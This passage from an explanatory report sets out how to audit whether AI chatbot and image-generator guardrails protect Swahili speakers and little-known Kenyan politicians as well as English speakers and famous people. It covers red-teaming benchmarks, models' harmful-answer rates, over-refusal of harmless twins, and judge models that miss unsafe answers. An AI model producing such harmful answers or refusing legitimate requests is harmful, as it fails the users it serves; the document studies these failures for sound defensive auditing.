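AI wrote the local versions of the tests, and fluent speakers rated their cultural fit 4.46 out of 5, so a company may be able to produce realistic tests without a community's help. But speakers in the same study often disagreed with the AI about which requests were harmless. Someone still has to choose the rule, although better training can make a model apply it equally well in Hausa and English.

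Azime and colleagues consulted two experts on AI governance in Africa when they chose their categories of harm, and *UbuntuGuard* (2026) based its test conversations on questions from experts familiar with African communities. Lucas and colleagues want communities to have more power than this. A community could allow research on its language data but forbid commercial use, claim a share of the benefits, or refuse any use of the data. They cite Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data.

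A community that refuses to share its language data could end up with weaker guardrails, because developers would have less to train on. Members of a community also disagree with each other, and a religious majority might want a chatbot to refuse questions that a gay teenager needs answered. Lucas and colleagues would keep universal rules for the most serious harms, such as child sexual abuse material and weapons instructions, and count refusals of legitimate questions as failures. But they would let the community define which questions are legitimate, so the teenager's protection would depend on who represents the community.

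## How can uneven protection be audited?

Researchers audit uneven protection by sending an AI system requests that differ only in their language, the country they concern or the person they depict. They then compare how often the guardrails fail for each group. Anyone with an account can do a rough version in an afternoon, but the result may mean little if the requests also differ in other ways or the sample is too small.

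Kenya is due to hold a general election in August 2027. Suppose a university team in Nairobi wants to find out before then whether a company's chatbot and image generator protect Kenyans as well as they protect Americans.

### Choosing the groups

An audit team should test language and country separately by sending requests about the Kenyan election and an American one, each in both Swahili and English. If it compared only Swahili requests about Kenya with English requests about the United States, and the Swahili requests got more unsafe answers, it couldn't tell whether the language or the country was responsible. English requests about the United States can serve as the reference group for the other three.

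Few tests separate language from country in this way. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models with attacks adapted to ten countries, each in a language of that country. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 64% of the attacks for the United Arab Emirates and 40% of those for the United States. Language and country change together, so either could explain the gap. The researchers also built each country's attacks separately, keeping those that had worked against other models, so the Emirati attacks may have been stronger.

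The team should test the company's own website rather than the API, which may lack the election filters that most voters would encounter.

### Should the requests be translated or written by native speakers?

Translation is the easiest way to get the same request in two languages. In the 2025 joint testing exercise, government AI safety bodies from eight countries and the EU tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They started with about 700 existing prompts. People and machine translation software produced more than 6,000 new translations, which native speakers checked.

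Even so, the exercise's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, concludes that literal translation isn't enough. For example, one prompt tested copyright protection using T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese reviewers were judging answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright has expired, so the model had no copyright reason to refuse.

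The alternative is to have native speakers write the requests. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 short prompts written in Albanian and meant to resemble what an ordinary user might type. They cover 11 kinds of harm, including self-harm, radicalisation and dangerous health advice. But Google Translate produced the English versions, and nobody systematically corrected them. If an auditor used them as the English reference, any translation errors would be in the English instead of the Albanian. The prompts are also all in Standard Albanian, and Zaghouani and colleagues warn that harmful slang is often in dialect.

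*TukaBench* allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. For it, translators put 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a widely used English collection, into seven African languages. It also includes 343 prompts about African situations, which people in Nigeria wrote in English and native speakers then translated and adapted. The table's averages for African languages are calculated from the paper's results for individual languages.

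| Harmful answers (%) | Translated prompts: English | Translated prompts: African languages | Local prompts: English | Local prompts: African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 32 | 23 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 18 | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 19 | 22 | 20 |

All five models gave more harmful answers in the African languages than in English on the translated prompts, but three of them gave fewer on the local prompts. The main reason is that the models did much worse in English on the local prompts than on the English originals of the translated ones. As with AdvBench, developers have probably trained their models on those well-known originals.

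*TukaBench* concludes that tests made only of translated prompts underestimate the risk of using a model in Africa. The figures support this, but they also suggest that such tests can exaggerate the gap between English and other languages.

The local prompts were also harder, because the researchers had dropped those that GPT-5.2 refused easily. But failure rates in English also rose on a third set, which added African names and institutions to the JailbreakBench prompts without this filtering. DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 12% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 2% to 17%.

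The gap also includes answers that missed the point. If these count as failures along with harmful answers, DeepSeek failed on 29% of the local prompts in English and 46% in the African languages.

The Kenyan team should therefore use both kinds of request in both languages. Native speakers could write half of the requests in Swahili and half in English, and bilingual people could correct every translation. Any damage from translation would then affect both languages about equally.

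To test for false claims about the election, the team could use the method in *Anecdoctoring* (2025), which builds test prompts from local fact-checks. The prompts then stay close to rumours that people actually spread, and the team can add new ones during the campaign. An open red-teaming event could reveal other local harms. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one in Singapore brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries, who got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes. Because participants choose what to try, such an event can't provide a failure rate, but it can show the team what to include in the main test.

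Finally, each harmful request needs a harmless twin with similar wording, to catch over-refusal. For example, a request for a notice giving the wrong polling date could be paired with a request for one giving the right date. A chatbot that refuses both provides no more protection from misinformation than having no chatbot at all.

### How can an audit measure fame?

To test whether an image generator protects famous people better, the team needs an objective measure of fame, such as the number of views a person's Wikipedia page received in the past year. Views vary enormously, so the team should group people by factors of ten (1,000 to 10,000 views, 10,000 to 100,000, and so on). Many candidates for county office have no page, so the team might count news articles about them instead. It should collect these figures before the test, since a scandal can make someone famous within a day.

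A simpler measure of fame is the office a person holds or seeks, from president down to county candidate. But this mixes fame with power, since a company might protect presidents because of their office even if few people looked them up.

Gender and country can distort the comparison too. If most of the famous people in a sample are American men and most of the obscure ones are Kenyan women, a gap between the two groups could be due to fame, gender or country. Matching avoids this problem by pairing people who have the same gender, country and office but differ in fame. For example, the team could pair a well-known woman in Kenya's parliament with a little-known woman in the same parliament, then do the same for men and for members of the US Congress.

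This design can't include county candidates, because hardly any of them are famous. To cover them, the team could estimate the effects of all four factors together with a logistic regression:

log odds of a block = a + b × log₁₀(page views + 1) + c × woman + d × Kenyan + e × national office

The last three factors are 1 if they apply to the person and 0 if they don't. The number b is how much the log odds of a block rise with each tenfold increase in views, when the other factors stay the same. The estimate is reliable only if the sample includes a good mix of people, such as little-known members of parliament and well-known governors.

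The team should send each request once with only the person's name and once with a photograph, since the generator may use different guardrails for each. The scene can be something companies tend to restrict but that does little harm, such as the person at a protest. The team doesn't need to publish the pictures and should delete them after scoring.

### Repeating the requests

As with bypass rates, some differences between languages are just chance. *IndicSafe* reports that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across 12 South Asian languages only 12.8% of the time. This sounds alarming, but its meaning depends on how the researchers counted agreement. Suppose they required the same verdict in all 12 languages, and that a model answers every prompt safely 85% of the time, whatever the language. The chance of 12 matching verdicts would be:

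0.85^12 + 0.15^12 ≈ 14%

A model with no language gap could produce a figure close to 12.8%. The team should therefore send each request several times in each language. In the joint testing exercise, the organisers compared three runs in English and two in Japanese, found them consistent enough, and used a single run for the results.

The team should also mix the groups and send all the requests in the same few days. If it tested English in June and Swahili in July, a change in the company's filters could look like a language gap. Stability AI's block rate, for instance, jumped within weeks before the 2024 US election. Because block rates can change this quickly, the team should repeat the audit closer to the vote.

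### Who should score the answers?

Scorers need more than two labels, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. In an example from Shukla and colleagues, someone asks in Kannada for help with a phishing email and the model replies with facts about the Kannada language. The team could use separate labels for refusals, harmful answers, answers that miss the point, and answers that begin with a warning and then help anyway. In the joint testing exercise, this last kind was the most common cause of disagreement between people and the model acting as judge.

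A model used as a judge can score thousands of answers cheaply, but its accuracy varies by language. In the exercise, the judge's labels differed from human labels for 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu answers, and 5% or less of the answers in each of four other languages out of the ten. The Japanese team published a detailed breakdown for 400 answers from each model.

| Japanese answers | First model | Second model |
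|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 (20%) | 30 (8%) |
| Of those, also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |

Outside Swahili, the judge never rejected an answer that a person had accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. It put the first model's failure rate at 10%, half the rate human reviewers found. In Swahili, it also marked some safe answers as unsafe.

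These comparisons may even overstate the judge's reliability. The human scorers could see its verdicts and which model had written each answer, and this may have made them more likely to agree with it. The Kenyan team should hide both from its scorers.

Newer judges aren't clearly reliable either. *TukaBench* had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers in six African languages and used the majority label. GPT-4.1 agreed with that label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. It averaged 65%, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.5. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 82.9% of 700 answers from seven countries, but their languages were mostly better resourced and their scoring categories were different.

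A judge that is more accurate in one language than another can completely hide a gap in safety between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of English answers and 18% of Swahili answers are unsafe. If the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers in English and 50% in Swahili, and raises no false alarms, it reports that 9% of answers are unsafe in both languages.

If people also score a random sample, the team can correct the judge's figures:

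true failure rate = (judge's failure rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of unsafe answers that the judge marks as unsafe, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe answers it marks as unsafe. In the Swahili example, (9% − 0)/(50% − 0) gives the true rate of 18%. The team needs to estimate the catch and false alarm rates separately for each language and model. In Japanese, the judge caught 51% of the first model's unacceptable answers but only 37% of the second's.

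Human scorers can also differ by language. In the joint testing exercise, the French and English scorers sometimes reached different verdicts on answers with similar content. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, but the rest, less than a fifth, may have come from the scorers. Having the same bilingual people score both languages would reduce this problem.

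People could score every answer in an audit of only two languages. With four groups, 435 harmful requests per group and a matching harmless request for each, one run produces 3,480 answers. At one minute per answer, scoring them would take 58 hours of work, or 116 if two people score every answer.

### How many requests does an audit need?

The figure of 435 comes from a standard calculation. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in English and 10% in Swahili. In a small sample, luck could easily hide this difference or even reverse it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of announcing one when none exists (the significance level). The number of requests needed in each group is roughly:

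n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 431, and the slightly more exact version used in the table gives 435.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Requests per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 76 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
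| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |

Detecting small gaps requires very large samples. The Albanian dataset is big enough overall to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%, but not within any single category of harm. The largest category, self-harm, has 395 prompts, which is slightly too few.

These numbers assume that the requests in the two groups are unrelated. If the team sends the same requests in both languages, it can compare the two answers to each one and may need fewer requests. Suppose 6% of requests fail only in Swahili and 1% fail only in English. About 220 matched requests would then be enough to detect the same gap of five percentage points. Matching reduces the number needed only if the same requests fail in both languages more often than expected by chance.

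Repeating requests doesn't make up for having too few different ones. If the team sends 87 requests five times each, it gets 435 answers, but the five answers to each request will usually be similar. If their correlation is 0.8, the 435 answers contain about as much information as 104 independent ones.

The number of people matters in tests of whether fame affects protection. A generator with a protected-person list might treat every request about one candidate the same way, so one request about each of 435 candidates is a better test than 435 requests about ten candidates.

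#### What do zero failures show?

The ten-prompt test of Language B showed how easily a small test can miss failures. The same formula gives an upper limit on the true failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true rate is 4.9%, the chance of no failures in 60 independent requests is about 5%, so a true rate of nearly 5% is still plausible after 60 safe answers. Dividing three by the number of requests gives a quick approximation of this limit.

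GPT-5.2, for example, gave no harmful answers to the 100 translated Swahili prompts in *TukaBench*, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The same calculation can help estimate the coverage of protected-person lists. If a generator accepts requests for all 60 candidates in a random sample, the list probably covers less than 5% of all candidates.

#### Many comparisons

An auditor who tests enough languages will find a gap somewhere by luck. If a model protects 20 languages exactly as well as English, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

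1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

This assumes that the comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true if they all use the same English results, but the problem remains. The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 languages would have to meet a level of 0.25%. To keep the 80% power, the team would need about 830 requests per group instead of 435.

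Controlling the false discovery rate is a less strict method that limits the expected share of reported gaps that are false. It suits a first search through many languages, after which the team can check the reported gaps with new requests. The Kenyan team has few groups to compare, so it could instead choose one main comparison in advance, such as Swahili against English for requests about Kenya, and treat the rest as exploratory.

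Ranking many models or languages brings further problems, such as the instability in Migone's rankings. With enough models and requests, an item response model like the Stanford team's can help.

### What should the team publish?

The team should publish the failure rate and the over-refusal rate for each group, along with the uncertainty in each gap between groups. If the guardrails fail on 5% of 435 English requests and 10% of 435 Swahili requests, the gap is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 8.5 points. This is evidence that Swahili speakers have weaker protection, but it doesn't establish that their risk is exactly double.

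Other researchers also need to know the dates, the model version, whether the team used the website or the API, where the requests came from and who scored the answers. The team should report comparisons that found no gap too, or readers will see only the languages with the worst results.

Publishing every harmful request would show attackers what works and let the company train on the exact test. The team can instead describe the kinds of request, share the full set with other researchers who apply for it, as Zaghouani and colleagues plan to do, and keep some requests back for the next round. It should also tell the company about serious failures before publication, with a fixed deadline so that the company can't delay the results until after the election.

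### Testing for sexual deepfakes without making them

Auditors shouldn't create sexual images of real people who haven't consented, even if they plan to delete the images. Creating such an image causes the harm that the guardrail is supposed to prevent, and it is a crime in some places. The company may also keep a copy of the image or of the uploaded photograph. Creating sexual images of children is never acceptable, even with consent.

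Auditors can instead test with consenting adults, as a reporter for The Verge did when he tried Grok on photographs of himself. Volunteers need to know which requests the auditors will send and what the company might do with their photographs, and they should be able to withdraw. Most volunteers won't be famous, so these tests can show how well a generator protects unknown people, but not how that compares with its protection of famous people.

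Synthetic faces avoid the problem of consent because they belong to nobody. Auditors can use them to test whether a filter detects nudity or a request to undress someone, and can vary the apparent age or ethnicity of the adults while keeping everything else the same. Synthetic faces don't work for testing a protected-person list, because they don't match anyone who could be on it. A generator might also treat a synthetic face differently from a real photograph.

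The company's refusal logs could help provide the missing comparison. They record requests that users have already made, so the auditor doesn't have to make new ones. But they leave out requests that the guardrail missed, so auditors would also need a random sample of accepted requests, with the images removed and names replaced by categories such as "member of parliament". With enough detail, the logs and the sample together could show how often people try to undress politicians in images and how often the filter stops them, which would separate exposure from protection.

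A company could also offer a test mode that returns the guardrail's decision without generating the picture. Auditors could then test requests for pictures of both well-known and little-known politicians, but this would miss failures in filters that check the finished image.

### What access does EU law give auditors?

Outsiders can run most of this audit through an ordinary account, though the company may close it. They can't get refusal logs that way. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some data from services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes to this data. Article 40(12) covers publicly available data, and Article 40(4) covers non-public data such as moderation records, which could plausibly include a chatbot's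 refusals.

The second route is stricter. Researchers must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" or a company's measures against them, and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). The first route is also open to non-profits, but chatbot conversations are mostly private, so there may be little public data to collect.

#### Which chatbots does the DSA cover?

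On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that OpenAI got four months to comply. Researchers therefore can't use the new rights until January 2027.

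ChatGPT's DSA designation is based on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations involve no search and that the status of the chat function is unsettled. They see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The same argument might extend to ChatGPT's image generator, but that is also unsettled.

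The DSA covered Microsoft's Copilot earlier because Microsoft had built it into Bing, a designated search engine. Stanusch and colleagues consider Gemini's status less clear because it has its own web address, although the Commission has asked Google about the election risks of generative AI. By the same reasoning, the DSA should cover Grok's image tool on X but not necessarily Grok's separate app. Specialised image and voice generators such as Midjourney and ElevenLabs had no designation of their own when the Commission designated ChatGPT.

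#### Does the right of access work in practice?

The route to non-public data opened on 28 October 2025 and has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly about social media. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained any data. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch describes its early application to study how Google's AI summaries affect news sites.

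One team applied for data from TikTok on the first day. The regulator rejected the application in February, after about 80 working days, on five of seven criteria, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Among other things, it found that the applicants hadn't proved their status as researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests. Two of them had taken part in an official pilot of the process, so less experienced applicants may struggle even more. Copilot lost most of its English election block in three months, so a team that waits this long for data could get it too late to help voters.

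Researchers have had more success with public data. In Democracy Reporting International's case against X, a Berlin court confirmed that researchers can enforce their right to access data themselves and sue in the country where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The Commission also ruled that X had broken the rules on access. Platforms can't use their terms of service to ban researchers from scraping public data, or refuse them because of where they are located, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. These decisions concern existing data and don't clearly protect an auditor who sends a chatbot thousands of harmful requests.

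The DSA covers research on risks in the EU, so the team in Nairobi couldn't rely on the danger to Kenyan voters alone. The team might argue that weak guardrails in Swahili also endanger people in Europe, since an attacker can use any language to make a fake of a European politician.

#### What does the AI Act add?

The EU AI Act places duties on developers but gives researchers no comparable right of access. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and reduce any systemic risks they find. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. An image generator can count as a general-purpose model, but these testing duties apply only if it is also among the most powerful. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so smaller image and voice generators may not be covered.

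Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, but it requires every signatory to assess only four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Election disinformation could count as manipulation, but a sexual deepfake of one councillor almost certainly wouldn't.

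Stanusch and colleagues explain that the AI Act and the DSA overlap when a company builds a model into a designated platform or search engine. The AI Act then presumes that following the DSA's rules on risk is enough to comply with its own, unless significant new risks emerge. For ChatGPT's search function, the DSA may therefore become the main source of both OpenAI's duties and outside researchers' rights.
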